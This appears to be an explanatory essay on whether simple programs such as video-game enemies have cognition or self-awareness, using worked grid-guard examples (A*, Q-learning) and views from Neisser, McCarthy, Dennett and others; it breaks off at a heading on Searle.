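# Do Simple Programs, Such as Video-Game Characters, Have Cognition or Self-Awareness?

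## How simple game characters work, and what is being asked about them

A non-player character, or NPC, is a video-game character controlled by the program rather than a person. Guards, monsters, shopkeepers and rival racers are all NPCs. Many behave as if they had simple minds. A guard notices the player, gives chase, loses the trail, searches the spot where the player last stood, and runs away when badly hurt. Players describe this behavior in the words they would use for an animal or a person, and it is hard to describe it briefly in any other way.

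Whether such words are ever literally true of a program is a question for philosophy of mind and cognitive science, and the answer depends a good deal on how cognition is defined. A neutral starting definition is the set of processes by which a system gets, keeps and uses information to guide what it does. Some theorists consider this sufficient. Others also require, for instance, internal states that mean something to the system itself, or a living body that has to keep itself going.

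It can look silly to ask this about a toy, but the toy has one great advantage over an animal, which is that nothing in it is hidden. Two people who disagree about whether a bee thinks may only be making different guesses about what goes on inside the bee. With a game guard there is nothing to guess. Anyone with the code and some patience can find every rule it follows and every number it keeps. If two people have both read the code and still disagree about whether the guard has cognition, they most likely disagree about what cognition is. (Experience may be a different matter, since people also dispute whether reading code could ever reveal it.)

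Being able to read a program's code is a poor reason to conclude that it has no cognition or self-awareness. In *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, Tomasik observes that people often stop caring about a system once they understand how it works, and quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that intelligence is "whatever machines haven't done yet". Tomasik also recalls the vivisectionists who cut open animals without anaesthetic because they took them for mere machines. Animals do have mechanisms, but that didn't mean they couldn't feel pain. The length of a program is also poor evidence that its characters have cognition, because a long program can do something trivial. The game Doom 3 has about 601,000 lines of code, but only a tiny fraction of a program like that governs how the characters behave.

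Game developers now have other tools. Yannakakis and Togelius's textbook covers methods from search and planning to large language models, according to The Video Game Library's *Artificial Intelligence and Games* (2025). A character that runs on a language model depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can simply read them to find out why it acts as it does. The small, older kind of program is the better test case because people debating it can know all the facts about how it works.

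### Two guards that react

In a simple game, a guard and a player stand on a grid of five squares by five. Each square has a column number and a row number, so (2,2) is the second square of the second row. Walls fill some of the other squares. The guard moves one square per turn, up, down, left or right. Four versions of this guard, each running a different program, are enough to illustrate nearly every argument about simple programs.

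The Patroller walks in a straight line until it hits a wall, then turns round. It keeps one piece of information, its current direction, and has one rule for changing it. If it starts at (2,2) heading right, it goes to (3,2), (4,2) and (5,2), reaches the edge of the grid, and comes back. The player's position does not affect it.

Goombas, the walking mushrooms that a player meets in the first few seconds of Nintendo's Super Mario Bros. (1985), are Patrollers. According to The Mushroom Kingdom, a fan site that catalogues the game's enemies, they move slowly left or right and change direction when they run into a pipe, a wall or another enemy. Eight instructions in the game's machine code carry out the turn. They reverse the sign of the Goomba's speed, flip its direction marker and store both, and none of them refers to Mario. Tomasik compares such creatures to a bouncing ball and adds that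 the ball is arguably more complicated, since it has acceleration and friction.

The Chaser is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one state from a short list and has rules for switching between them. It has three states: patrol, chase and flee. In patrol, it behaves like the Patroller. When the player comes within three squares, it switches to chase and steps to any free neighbouring square that brings it closer to the player. It returns to patrol when the player is more than five squares away. The Chaser also has hit points, a number many games use to track how much more damage a character can take. It starts with 100. Whenever the number falls below 30, it switches to flee and steps away from the player until something restores its hit points to 30 or more. If each blow from the player removes 15 points, the Chaser flees after the fifth blow, when it has 25 left.

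When the player is four squares away, a Chaser keeps patrolling if it was already on patrol and keeps pursuing if it was already in pursuit. Its stored state makes it act differently in the same surroundings, depending on what happened earlier. Still, both guards described so far are reactive programs, because fixed rules determine their next action from their present input and at most a few stored states.

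The Hammer Bros. in Super Mario Bros., turtles that usually come in pairs, work much like the Chaser. They shuffle back and forth throwing hammers, and The Mushroom Kingdom reports that they walk towards the player after about 110 seconds on the game's clock. On every frame, the program subtracts Mario's horizontal position from the turtle's, and the sign of the result determines which way the turtle faces. Once the timer for this charge runs out, the program also makes the turtle move left if Mario is on its left. If Mario has already passed to the right, the turtle faces him but does not charge. This is because the programmers wrote the charge for one direction only, though a player would probably think the turtle had lost interest.

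Hammer Bros. have no flee state, but many role-playing games have characters that store hit points and follow crude rules to preserve them. Tomasik describes the hit points as an explicit representation of the character's "welfare level". Both that phrase and the word "flee" need care, because a programmer could name the Chaser's third state "terrified" or "state 3" and the guard would move in exactly the same way. Tomasik makes this point about state machines in general, saying that human-sounding labels are not evidence of more complexity than the code contains.

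### A guard that plans

The Chaser gets stuck when walls block every square that would bring it closer to the player. Suppose it stands at (2,2), the player stands at (4,3), and there are walls on (3,2) and (2,3). Those are the only two squares that would bring it closer, so it stands still for as long as the player does.

The Planner gets round the wall. It stores a map of the grid and the position where it last saw the player, and it searches the map for a route before it moves. The search method is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) set out in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* and which game programmers still use everywhere. A* gives each square a score:

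score = steps taken to reach the square + estimated steps from there to the goal

The search repeatedly picks the square with the lowest score and scores its neighbours, until the lowest-scoring square is the goal. It also records how it reached each square, so that it can trace the route back from the goal to the start.

The first case is the open grid without the walls, with the guard at (2,2) and the player at (4,3). The estimate is the number of columns plus the number of rows between a square and the player. Moving to (3,2) takes one step and leaves one column and one row to cross, so the score is 1 + 2 = 3. Moving to (1,2) also takes one step but leaves three columns and one row, so the score is 1 + 4 = 5. Of the other two neighbours, (2,3) scores 3 and (2,1) scores 5. A* continues from either of the squares that score 3 and finds a route of three steps.

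With the walls back on (3,2) and (2,3), only the two squares that score 5 remain. If the search tries (1,2) first, the next square, (1,3), also scores 5, but the one after that scores 7, so the search switches to (2,1). Every square from there to the player, through (3,1), (4,1) and (4,2), scores 5. The guard's first step is away from the player, which the Chaser never takes in its chase state.

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* finds a shortest route whenever the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance. Their example was a road map, with the straight-line distance between two cities as the estimate, since no road can be shorter than that. On the grid, counting columns and rows also never overestimates the distance, because walls can only lengthen a route. An estimate of zero everywhere would guarantee a shortest route too, but the search would have to examine many more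 squares.

The Planner can also be mistaken in a way that the first two guards cannot. If the player moves out of sight, from (4,3) to (5,5), the stored position stays at (4,3). The Planner then finds a valid route to (4,3) and follows it to an empty square.

The best-documented game characters similar to the Planner are the enemy soldiers in F.E.A.R., a shooting game that Monolith Productions released in 2005. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) explained to game developers how they work. The soldiers use A* twice, once to find paths through the level and once to find sequences of actions. In the second search, the "squares" are possible states of the world, which the program describes with a short list of variables (whether the target is dead, whether the weapon is loaded), and the "steps" are actions. Each action has preconditions, effects and a numerical weight. Attacking makes the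 target dead but requires a loaded weapon, and reloading makes the weapon loaded. A soldier with an empty gun and the goal of killing the enemy therefore arrives at the plan "reload, then attack", although no programmer wrote that sequence. The soldiers' state machine has three states, like the Chaser's, and Orkin admits that these are effectively two, going somewhere and playing an animation.

This design separates goals from actions, so characters with the same goals can behave differently. Orkin demonstrates this by giving a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier patrols and shoots. The assassin runs about concealed from view, sticks to a wall and, when it spots the player, jumps down and attacks with its fists. The rat has no action that can harm anyone, so its search for a way to kill the enemy always fails and it keeps patrolling.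 The soldiers can also make a new plan when something goes wrong. If the player holds a door shut, the soldier tries the door, records that it will not open, tries kicking it, and finally dives through the window.

Players admired these soldiers for some abilities that were not in the code. The soldiers appeared to carry out flanking attacks, but Orkin reports that the game had no flanking routine. When a soldier's cover failed, it went to the nearest cover on its list, and if a wall stood in between, the route sometimes brought the soldier out at the player's side. The last survivor of a squad called for reinforcements. The call summoned nobody, but the player met more soldiers further on and naturally assumed that they had come in response. Orkin calls the soldiers' apparent conversation "smoke and mirrors", because the program chose the lines after it had decided on the action. The same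 paper also concludes that planning in real time gives characters "the ability to reason". These claims are compatible because, although someone watching the screen could not tell the difference, the program searched through possible actions to plan a reload but only played a sound file for the reinforcement call.

### A guard that learns

The Learner starts with a table that holds one number for each combination of square and move, but it has no map and no rule about chasing. If the player stays put, a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves requires 100 numbers, which all start at zero. Each number estimates how much reward will follow, sooner or later, from making that move in that square. The guard usually picks the move with the highest number for its current square, but occasionally tries another.

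The method for improving the numbers is tabular Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning, which is the general name for learning by trial, error and reward. Watkins introduced it in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave a full proof that it works. After every move the program changes one entry in the table:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × best Q(s′)]

Q(s, a) is the table's entry for making move a in square s, r is the immediate reward, and "best Q(s′)" is the highest entry for s′, the square where the guard ends up. The learning rate α sets how far new experience overrides the old value, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The program blends its old estimate with a new one, which is the reward it has just received plus the table's discounted estimate of future rewards.

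Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. Catching the player earns 10 and ends the run, and no other move earns anything. Suppose the guard's last two moves before a catch are the same in every run. In the first run, the next-to-last move leads to a square whose entries are all zero, so its entry stays at 0. The last move earns 10, so its entry rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. In the second run, the next-to-last move leads to a square with an entry of 5, so its entry becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.25. The last move's entry rises to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5. After a third run the two entries are 4.5 and 8.75. With more runs they approach 9 and 10, and entries for squares further back rise in the same way, until the table leads the guard to the player from any starting square.

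Watkins and Dayan proved that the entries converge, with probability 1, on the values for the best possible play if the rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every move in every square, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. A rate fixed at 0.5 breaks the last condition, but the entries still converge on this grid because the same move always has the same result. Convergence may still be slow. If the player moves to another corner, the Planner needs only a new target, but the Learner's hundred numbers still lead it to the old corner until many more runs have overwritten them.

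The Learner is a program that changes its later behaviour in light of results. Goombas and Hammer Bros. don't do this. The F.E.A.R. soldier that records a stuck door comes slightly closer, but its goals and actions stay as the designers wrote them. Most of the game characters Tomasik surveyed had no reinforcement learning, so the documented example comes from research. Watkins and Dayan's agent moves around a small, finite world, picks from a fixed set of actions at each step and collects rewards, a description that also fits a guard on a grid. They call its method, Q-learning, a primitive form of learning, but they explain the term for the best entry in the next square as "the best the agent thinks it can do". Programmers often use such language as a convenient shorthand, and philosophers disagree about whether it is ever more than that.

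### Four questions

When people ask whether a game character "really thinks", they may be asking any of four questions, and much of the argument about simple programs comes from answering one of them with evidence about another.

They may be asking whether the character is intelligent. In the everyday sense, intelligence is about how well a system reaches its goals in a range of circumstances, so it comes in degrees, and we can compare characters by testing them. The Chaser does as well as the Planner on an open grid, but much worse when there are a few walls.

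Whether a game character has cognition depends on the kind of process inside it, not on how well that process works. A very stupid animal may have cognition, while a very effective mousetrap presumably doesn't, though explaining why takes some effort under the broadest definitions.

Self-awareness concerns a system's relation to itself. The Chaser checks its own hit points, and Tomasik is willing to call this sort of thing "self-awareness", in quotation marks and only as the barest rudiment. One research project has gone further and presented a version of Mario as self-aware. A stricter use of the word requires a self-model, which is an internal representation of the system's own body, state or abilities that it uses to predict or to choose. The Chaser's hit points are a single number that triggers a retreat, which falls far short of most people's idea of a self-model.

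The last question is whether the character has experiences. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, and usually explain it by saying that there is something it is like to be the system, as there is something it is like to have a toothache. Most people find this question absurd when it is asked about a Chaser with 25 hit points, but it matters most to anyone worried about how to treat such characters.

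A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Someone who says "It runs away when it is hurt, so it must be afraid" is inferring an experience from behaviour. The Chaser does run away, but the program produces that behaviour just by comparing one number with 30. Someone who says "It only follows rules, so it can't be intelligent" is confusing how the guard gets its results with how good those results are. Intelligence, in the everyday sense, is about how good they are. Mental words are useful for predicting the Planner, but that doesn't settle much about the other questions, although Daniel Dennett, who named this way of predicting things the intentional stance, thought there was rather little left to settle once such words were useful.

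### Mind as a process

How someone answers the last three questions depends partly on what they think a mind is. On the substance view, most associated with René Descartes, a mind is a special non-physical thing that a body may have or lack. A guard made of code lacks it, and better code would not change that. On the process view, having a mind depends only on what a system does and how it is organised. Tomasik supports this view by pointing out that a game character runs on transistors and a person runs on neurons, and that the smallest parts of both are simple physical operations that neither think nor feel. Dismissing the guard because it is "only" electrons moving about would therefore mean dismissing people too. The comparison answers that objection, but it gives no reason to think the guard has a mind, because a brain is organised very differently from a three-state machine.

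The best-known form of the process view is functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its links to other states, whatever the system is made of. On this account, pain is whatever state typically results from injury, makes the creature pull away, and causes distress and a wish for it to stop. If a state in a silicon machine had all of those connections, it would be pain. The Chaser's flee state has a cause (low hit points) and an effect (retreat), so it is at least a candidate for fear. But fear in a person also sharpens attention, stirs up memories, changes what the person expects and can give way to courage, and the flee state does none of this. Functionalism leaves open how many of these connections a state needs, so some functionalists may conclude that the Chaser has far too few for the word to apply, while others, including Tomasik, may see a difference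 of degree.

Someone can also accept the process view and reject functionalism. People who tie cognition to life, for example, think the relevant process is the one by which a body keeps producing and repairing itself, and no arrangement of code on a grid does that. Most people who argue about simple programs accept some form of the process view. They cannot rule out the guards by pointing to a missing ingredient, so they have to say which process counts as cognition and then check which of the four guards, if any, carries it out.

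## The view that cognition is any processing of information that guides action

The broadest published definitions of cognition are close to the neutral one that the discussion of the guards began with. Ulric Neisser gave the classic version in 1967, in a book that psychologists often treat as the founding text of cognitive psychology. He defined cognition as every process by which sensory input is "transformed, reduced, elaborated, stored, recovered, and used", including processes that run without the relevant stimulus, as when someone recalls a face. The definition is still in use. *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019) presents eleven contributors' explanations of the term in the journal Current Biology, and two of them, Jennifer Mather and Thomas Suddendorf, start from Neisser's wording.

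Sara Shettleworth, who studies animal minds, defined cognition as the mechanisms that let animals "acquire, process, store, and act on information from the environment", including perception, learning, memory and decision making. *The cognitive cell*, a paper on the behaviour of bacteria, describes this definition as mostly uncontroversial in comparative psychology and then applies it to microbes, which Shettleworth may not have had in mind. If the definition is not restricted to animals, nothing else in it specifies what the system must be made of.

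Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition*, define a cognitive system as one that can learn. Briefly's *Where Do Cognition and Consciousness Begin?*, a digest of an article in Psychology Today, gives their longer definition of cognition as the set of processes behind the "value-sensitive acquisition, encoding, evaluation, storage, retrieval, decoding and transmission of information". A value-sensitive system distinguishes what is beneficial from what is harmful and behaves accordingly. Ginsburg and Jablonka conclude that all living systems are cognitive, and so are all artificial systems that learn.

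Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, treat cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. They place systems on three maps rather than drawing a line between cognitive and non-cognitive ones. The first map covers engineered tissues and living things without neurons, such as slime moulds; the second covers animals and artificial agents; and the third covers pairs of humans and AI systems. The second map has three axes: how complex a system's computations are, how much it interacts with others, and how much agency it has, meaning how far it regulates its interactions with its surroundings to keep itself in existence. Artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low. The paper still counts "simple rule-based automata", a description that fits even the Patroller, among the non-living cognitive entities.

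### The argument for admitting programs

The best case for calling some programs cognitive is short:

1. Cognition is a process, namely getting, keeping and using information to guide action.
2. The same process can run in different materials.
3. Some programs run this process.
4. So those programs have cognition, and anyone who denies it must find a difference in the process, because a difference in material is not enough.

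The claim that cognition does not depend on what a system is made of has good support. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, discusses Stentor, a single-celled organism that can learn in a simple way and select among actions. An algorithm could in principle describe everything that controls its behaviour, and transistors could then carry out the same algorithm. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, adopt the rule that the same words should describe systems with the same informational properties, whatever they are made of. They add that describing two systems in the same words does not imply that they have equal moral status.

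If cognition consists of processing information, as this view holds, then a program that simulates cognition has it, just as a program that simulates a pocket calculator really does calculate. A common objection is that a simulation is not the real thing, since a program that simulates a stomach digests nothing. But digestion, unlike calculation, is not a form of information processing.

One could still find a difference in the process, and Farnsworth offers one. An autonomous agent, on that account, needs a goal of its own and organisational closure, which means that the interactions among its parts produce the whole without outside help. So far only organisms have both. Unlike the Chaser, a cell builds and repairs itself while it runs. This is a difference in process, so defenders of the argument can reply only that cognition doesn't require these things. Solé and colleagues point to another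 difference, that the goals of artificial agents come from outside, but this is less clearly about the process. Suppose one programmer sets the Chaser to flee at 30 hit points, and another lets an evolutionary search settle on 30. The two versions of the Chaser have different histories, but from then on they do exactly the same thing.

The premise that some programs carry out this process is weaker than it looks. Shettleworth's definition requires information "from the environment", and a game guard's environment consists of other numbers in the same computer's memory. The Chaser "sees" the player by reading two coordinates, and the boundary between guard and grid exists because a programmer divided the code that way. Kagan and colleagues note that boundaries are fuzzy whenever one information-processing system sits inside a larger one, as all living systems do. The boundary has some function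 in the Planner, because the position it has stored for the player can differ from the player's real one.

Whether two systems run "the same process" also depends on how detailed the description is. A Planner and a rat in a maze both get information, store it and use it to reach a goal. In more detail they have much less in common, since a list of squares with scores is very different from a rat's brain. The premise that defines cognition sets the level of detail, so most of the argument depends on it. The argument is effective against someone who accepts the broad definition but denies that programs have cognition because they run on silicon. Someone who thinks cognition is a more specific process can reject the definition without having to answer the rest of the argument.

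### Requiring an internal state

Some broad definitions of cognition still exclude devices that merely react. In *Cognitive Development of the Web*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) require a cognitive agent to have an internal state that helps to select its response at that moment. If the event the agent has just encountered is enough to determine the response, they treat the response as trivial, however much processing it involved.

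For Veitas and Weinbaum, cognition requires a system to select what it responds to, what it does, or both. On this criterion, they count a thermostat as a rudimentary cognitive agent because nobody can predict its response to a change in temperature without knowing its current state. If it turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, for example, the heating may be on or off at 20 degrees, depending on which limit the room crossed last. They exclude an electron in an electromagnetic field because it responds to every difference in the field, and the difference alone determines the response. They also exclude a simple electronic calculator, even though it processes far more information than a thermostat, because the sequence of button presses determines what it displays.

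Excluding the calculator is a mistake by their own criterion. The criterion concerns the response to the immediate event, and a calculator's response depends on what it has stored. Pressing "=" displays 5 after 2 + 3 and 6 after 2 + 4. The input alone determines the output only if "input" means the whole sequence of presses, but then the thermostat fails too, since the sequence of past temperatures determines whether the heating is on. The criterion should therefore classify both devices the same way. It does exclude devices like a doorbell, which does the same thing at every press.

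Kagan and colleagues sort systems in a similar way, though they are looking for a necessary condition for agency rather than defining cognition. Their lowest class has no memory, the next has memory but fixed rules, and the highest, the only one that can have agency, changes its own rules as a result of its activity. Unlike Veitas and Weinbaum, they put the classic on/off thermostat in the memoryless class, but they list a "bang-bang" thermostat, usually another name for the same device, in the class with memory. Perhaps they have different designs in mind, since a thermostat needs memory if it switches on and off at two different temperatures but not if it uses a single one.

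The Patroller, the Chaser and the Planner all have memory and fixed rules. The Learner seems to belong in the highest class, because its moves depend on a table that changes with experience. But someone could also call the table's hundred numbers its memory and the updating formula its fixed rule, which would put it in the same class as the other three.

Even very simple things also have internal state. A bouncing ball's next position depends on its velocity as well as its current position, and the Patroller's stored direction plays much the same role as that velocity. To avoid counting the ball as cognitive, Veitas and Weinbaum have to rely on their requirement of selection. It isn't obvious that the Patroller, which turns at every wall and responds to nothing else, selects any more than the ball does.

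### Thermostats, spreadsheets and degrees

Critics object that the broad definitions cover far too much. A thermostat gets information about a room and uses it to control the heating. A spreadsheet takes in figures, transforms and stores them, and can send a warning when a total goes over budget. Both seem to fit Neisser's and Shettleworth's definitions, except for the words "sensory" and "animals".

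Some authors count much stranger things as cognitive. *On The Role of Intentionality in Knowledge Representation* (2025) defines a cognitive agent as anything attentive that receives input from outside, processes it and reacts, with examples ranging from a single atom absorbing photons to an entire city. Nakajima (2024), in *Unification of Mind and Matter through Hierarchical Extension of Cognition*, extends the term "cognition" to any entity that changes its state in relation to states outside it, which covers ordinary physical and chemical events. Nakajima does not think atoms are aware of anything. If cognition is this common, saying that a game guard has it means only that the guard's surroundings affect it.

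In *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, Nejad Kourki (2025) reports a warning by Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims that if biologists count every kind of responsiveness or regulation as cognition, nothing separates cognition from the rest of what living things do, and the concept becomes "explanatorily inert". Lars Chittka, a contributor to Bayne and colleagues, thinks some scholars apply the word to any neat piece of biological problem solving because it lets them make fashionable claims and interests the editors of prestigious journals. Readers take "cognition in plants" to mean that plants think, when the evidence shows only that they process information.

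Defenders can reply that cognition comes in degrees. Mass is a useful concept even though a speck of dust has some, because we want to know how much mass a thing has. Similarly, a thermostat could have a trace of cognition, a Planner more and a rat vastly more. Veitas and Weinbaum take this approach when they ask what stage of development an agent has reached instead of whether it is cognitive.

Mass, however, has a scale. Solé and colleagues say plainly that their map of systems without neurons has no metric and shows only relative positions, and they describe their maps in general as non-metric. With several axes, two systems may also have no overall order. The Planner does more computing than the Chaser, but only the Chaser has a rule for preserving its hit points. They do propose a formula for one axis, agency:

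agency = |∂J/∂π|

Here π is the system's policy, its way of choosing actions. J is the expected total, over some period, of a quantity that measures how far the system is from breaking down. Agency is how much J changes when the policy changes. Applying the formula to a game guard requires first deciding what breaking down means for it. If the quantity is hit points, the Chaser has some agency, because it would lose them sooner without the rule to flee. But the game can load the guard again, and if hit points don't count for that reason, the Chaser may have no agency.

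The reply also makes "yes, it has cognition" nearly uninformative. If a thermostat has cognition too, saying that the Chaser has it doesn't imply that the Chaser understands anything. This broad use of the word may suit a scientist who wants to compare slime moulds with robots, but it is little help to someone who wants to know whether the guard has anything in common with a person who is looking for someone.

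### What eleven researchers mean by the word

Cecilia Heyes, in Bayne and colleagues, divides researchers into liberals and conservatives about cognition. Liberals, who include Heyes, call a process cognitive if it handles information adaptively and is useful to model as computation. Conservatives reserve the word for reasoning, which involves beliefs, desires and sentence-like representations and is typically conscious. Heyes considers both uses legitimate but thinks confusing them causes problems. For example, rooks can drop stones into water to bring a floating worm within reach. This is certainly cognition in the liberal sense, but Heyes thinks it is no better evidence of reasoning than a rat pressing a lever for food. Similarly, showing that a video-game guard processes information does not show that it thinks.

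The other contributors do not all fit into two camps. Richard Byrne's definition is as broad as Neisser's, but Byrne regards cognition as an approach to explaining behaviour, so he thinks anyone who asks which animals are cognitive is "doomed to disappointment". Bence Ölveczky spent a month asking colleagues what they meant by the word. Their answers included that cognition requires learning, that it isn't a reflex and that it needs stored models. He suggests that neuroscientists consider giving up the word. Tim Bayne ties cognition to concepts, which a thinker must be able to recombine and to use when the thing itself is absent. For example, someone who can think "the lion wants to eat me" must also be able to think "I want to eat the lion". The Planner keeps its record of the player's position after the player disappears, but it cannot recombine the record's parts to represent the player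 as looking for the guard.

*A property cluster theory of cognition* also finds the prominent definitions too vague. It starts from the tests that comparative psychologists use to tell cognitive from non-cognitive behaviour. It then identifies cognition with the kind of process that tends to produce the cluster of properties those tests are based on. On this view, a system could have some of these properties and lack others.

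Barbara Webb, another contributor to Bayne and colleagues, offers the sharpest contrast for simple programs. She concludes that cognition is the ability to use a model. This excludes tracking or evading something that is present to the senses, which is all the Chaser does when it chases or flees. Webb also distinguishes model-free agents, which pick the action with the best stored value for their current state, from model-based agents, which look ahead through possible sequences of actions to find one that reaches their goal. Q-learning is model-free and A* searches a model, so on Webb's definition the Planner has cognition and the Learner does not. On Ginsburg and Jablonka's definition, which requires learning, the Learner has cognition and the Planner does not. The two definitions seldom conflict so directly among animals, because in Ginsburg and Jablonka's account of evolution animals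 that plan appear only after animals that learn, but a programmer can write either ability without the other.

### How the four guards come out

None of these authors discusses the four guards. The verdicts in the table are this report's, reached by applying the authors' criteria to the guards' code.

| Guard | Handles information to guide action | Internal state helps select the action | Learns from results | Uses a model to look ahead |
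|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patroller | Barely | Doubtful | No | No |
| Chaser | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learner | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Patroller detects a wall, stores a direction and uses it, so it technically meets the broadest definitions. Its stored direction affects where it goes, but if cognition also requires selecting some information from the rest, the Patroller has hardly a stronger claim to it than the ball. The Chaser is a clearer case because its state can determine whether it patrols or pursues, and it selects the player's distance and its own hit points from everything else on the grid.

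The Planner fits Neisser's definition best, because the information it stores keeps guiding it after the player is out of sight. It fails the learning criterion unless recording a new position counts as learning, in which case the spreadsheet would meet the criterion too. The Learner meets it, at least in its mechanism, because its rewards separate better moves from worse ones. It is less clear whether the Learner is "value-sensitive" in Ginsburg and Jablonka's full sense, because they refer to what is beneficial or harmful, and catching the player earns the guard 10 points but does not benefit it.

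## When treating a program as having beliefs is justified

Neisser, Shettleworth and those who followed them define cognition by what goes on inside a system. Another approach is to consider what an observer gains by saying that a video-game guard believes the player is behind the wall and wants to catch them. On this approach, people can justifiably describe a program in mental terms when doing so helps them predict and explain what it does. Some supporters go further and hold that having beliefs is just being a system that people can usefully describe this way.

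### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He added that doing so is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

The paper's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heating on one degree below the chosen temperature and off one degree above it. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather, its own beliefs, or even whether the heating is on. It doesn't have to understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language, not to the thermostat. McCarthy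 concedes that we can understand thermostats without ascribing beliefs to them. He uses the example because it shows how little the ascription involves, and partly to provoke people who consider such talk sloppy.

A fault in McCarthy's own heating is a better example of why it can be useful to describe a machine as having beliefs. It was too hot upstairs, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was wrong. The downstairs controller had tried to turn off the flow of hot water, but a valve was stuck. An engineer could describe all of these faults in terms of switches and pipes, but describing them in mental terms makes it quicker to distinguish false information from failed action, which call for different repairs.

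Describing a program as having beliefs can be useful even to someone who has all of its code, as with the four guards. A patient person could work out everything the program will do without using the word "belief", but McCarthy argues that knowing a program is different from knowing what state it is in. Someone who has read the Planner's code still doesn't know, in the middle of a game, which position it has stored for the player, and "it thinks the player is at (4,3)" gives that position in a few words. Simulating the program may also take far too long. In addition, a programmer can often find a bug by asking which false belief would produce the mistake before looking for the line of code responsible.

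McCarthy also gives criteria for choosing between ascriptions of belief. The beliefs should mostly agree with one another and change sensibly as information comes in, the system should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and the list of beliefs should be as short as the behaviour allows. Because shorter lists are better, a stone should be ascribed no beliefs. McCarthy expected that two very different ascriptions would seldom fit the same system equally well. He compared finding the right one to breaking a cipher, where a second solution almost never turns up unless the message is very short. This is less reassuring for simple programs, because a character like a Goomba does so little that very different ascriptions may fit its behaviour equally well.

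### Three ways to predict a guard

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three stances for predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one predicts its behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. This is far too laborious for a chess move, but it is the only stance from which one can predict breakdowns. From the design stance, one works through the program's instructions, assuming that every part does its job. From the intentional stance, one asks which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals and information. The same person can, without inconsistency, use the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

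All three stances also work on the Planner. An observer using the physical stance would follow voltages through the console, and one using the design stance would carry out the A* search by hand, square by square. With the intentional stance, an observer who knows that the Planner last saw the player at (4,3) looks at the map and expects it to take the shortest route there. This is by far the quickest method, but it doesn't predict which route the Planner will take when two are equally short. An observer who knows how the program breaks ties can predict that using the design stance.

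In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour can be explained and predicted by ascribing beliefs to it. This definition does not require that the system really has beliefs, and calling them "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" would not change the predictions. Dennett later made the stronger claim that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if ascribing beliefs to it reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour.

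The argument for the stronger line is that the stance picks out real patterns. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett imagines a Martian who tracks human affairs by physics alone. When an ordinary human prediction comes true after many twists, it seems marvelous to anyone who lacks the concepts of belief and desire. The Planner shows a small version of this pattern. If someone puts a crate in its path, it takes different steps but still reaches the same square.

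Gershenson, in *On the Notion of Cognition*, gives the observer an even larger role. Partly from simulated animals that managed the same tasks with very different controllers, Gershenson concludes that cognition is "rather observed than possessed" by a system. On this view, a system knows what to do if it acts successfully in a context where some observer counts the result as success. A bee is cognitive in the context of navigation but not in the context of chess. Even a tree knows when spring comes, and a rock knows how to fall, if someone can find a context where saying so makes sense. Gershenson argues that people still cannot say whatever they like, because they agree on contexts and check them against a shared world.

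One of Gershenson's reasons is that no system has cognition as one of its elements, but a car can travel at 60 kilometres an hour without having speed as one of its parts. The rock is a weak example because a dropped rock cannot fall incorrectly. The Planner can walk to an empty square by mistake, so saying that it knew where the player was is informative.

### Goombas and Hammer Bros. by stance

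Tomasik uses the stances to sort game characters. The squirrels in Squirrel Eat Squirrel, a 396-line teaching game, rank lowest. They wander at random, and the player's squirrel eats the smaller ones and is hurt by the larger ones, much as a planet absorbs an asteroid but breaks up when it hits a bigger planet. Tomasik thinks the physical stance is enough for these squirrels and for Goombas. The Hammer Bros. come closer to deserving the intentional stance, because one can say that they have beliefs about where Mario is and want to hit him with hammers.

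Strictly speaking, the design stance is the one that works for a Goomba. People use the rule that Goombas turn round at obstacles, rather than the physics of the console, to predict that one will turn at a pipe. Tomasik's point still holds with this correction, since neither the physical stance nor the design stance involves attributing beliefs.

The Hammer Bros. are a more awkward case than Tomasik allows, because they charge in only one direction. Once Mario has got past one, an observer who assumes it wants to get at him will wrongly predict a charge, while an observer who knows the code will predict correctly. Dennett expected failures of this kind, because the intentional stance assumes good design. The stance still works well enough for a player where the design has no gap.

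The stance also fits many things that are not characters. Tomasik mentions search engines, corporations and query optimisers (programs that choose an efficient way to look something up in a database). People predict the behaviour of all three by asking what each one knows and is trying to achieve.

### Searle's falling stone

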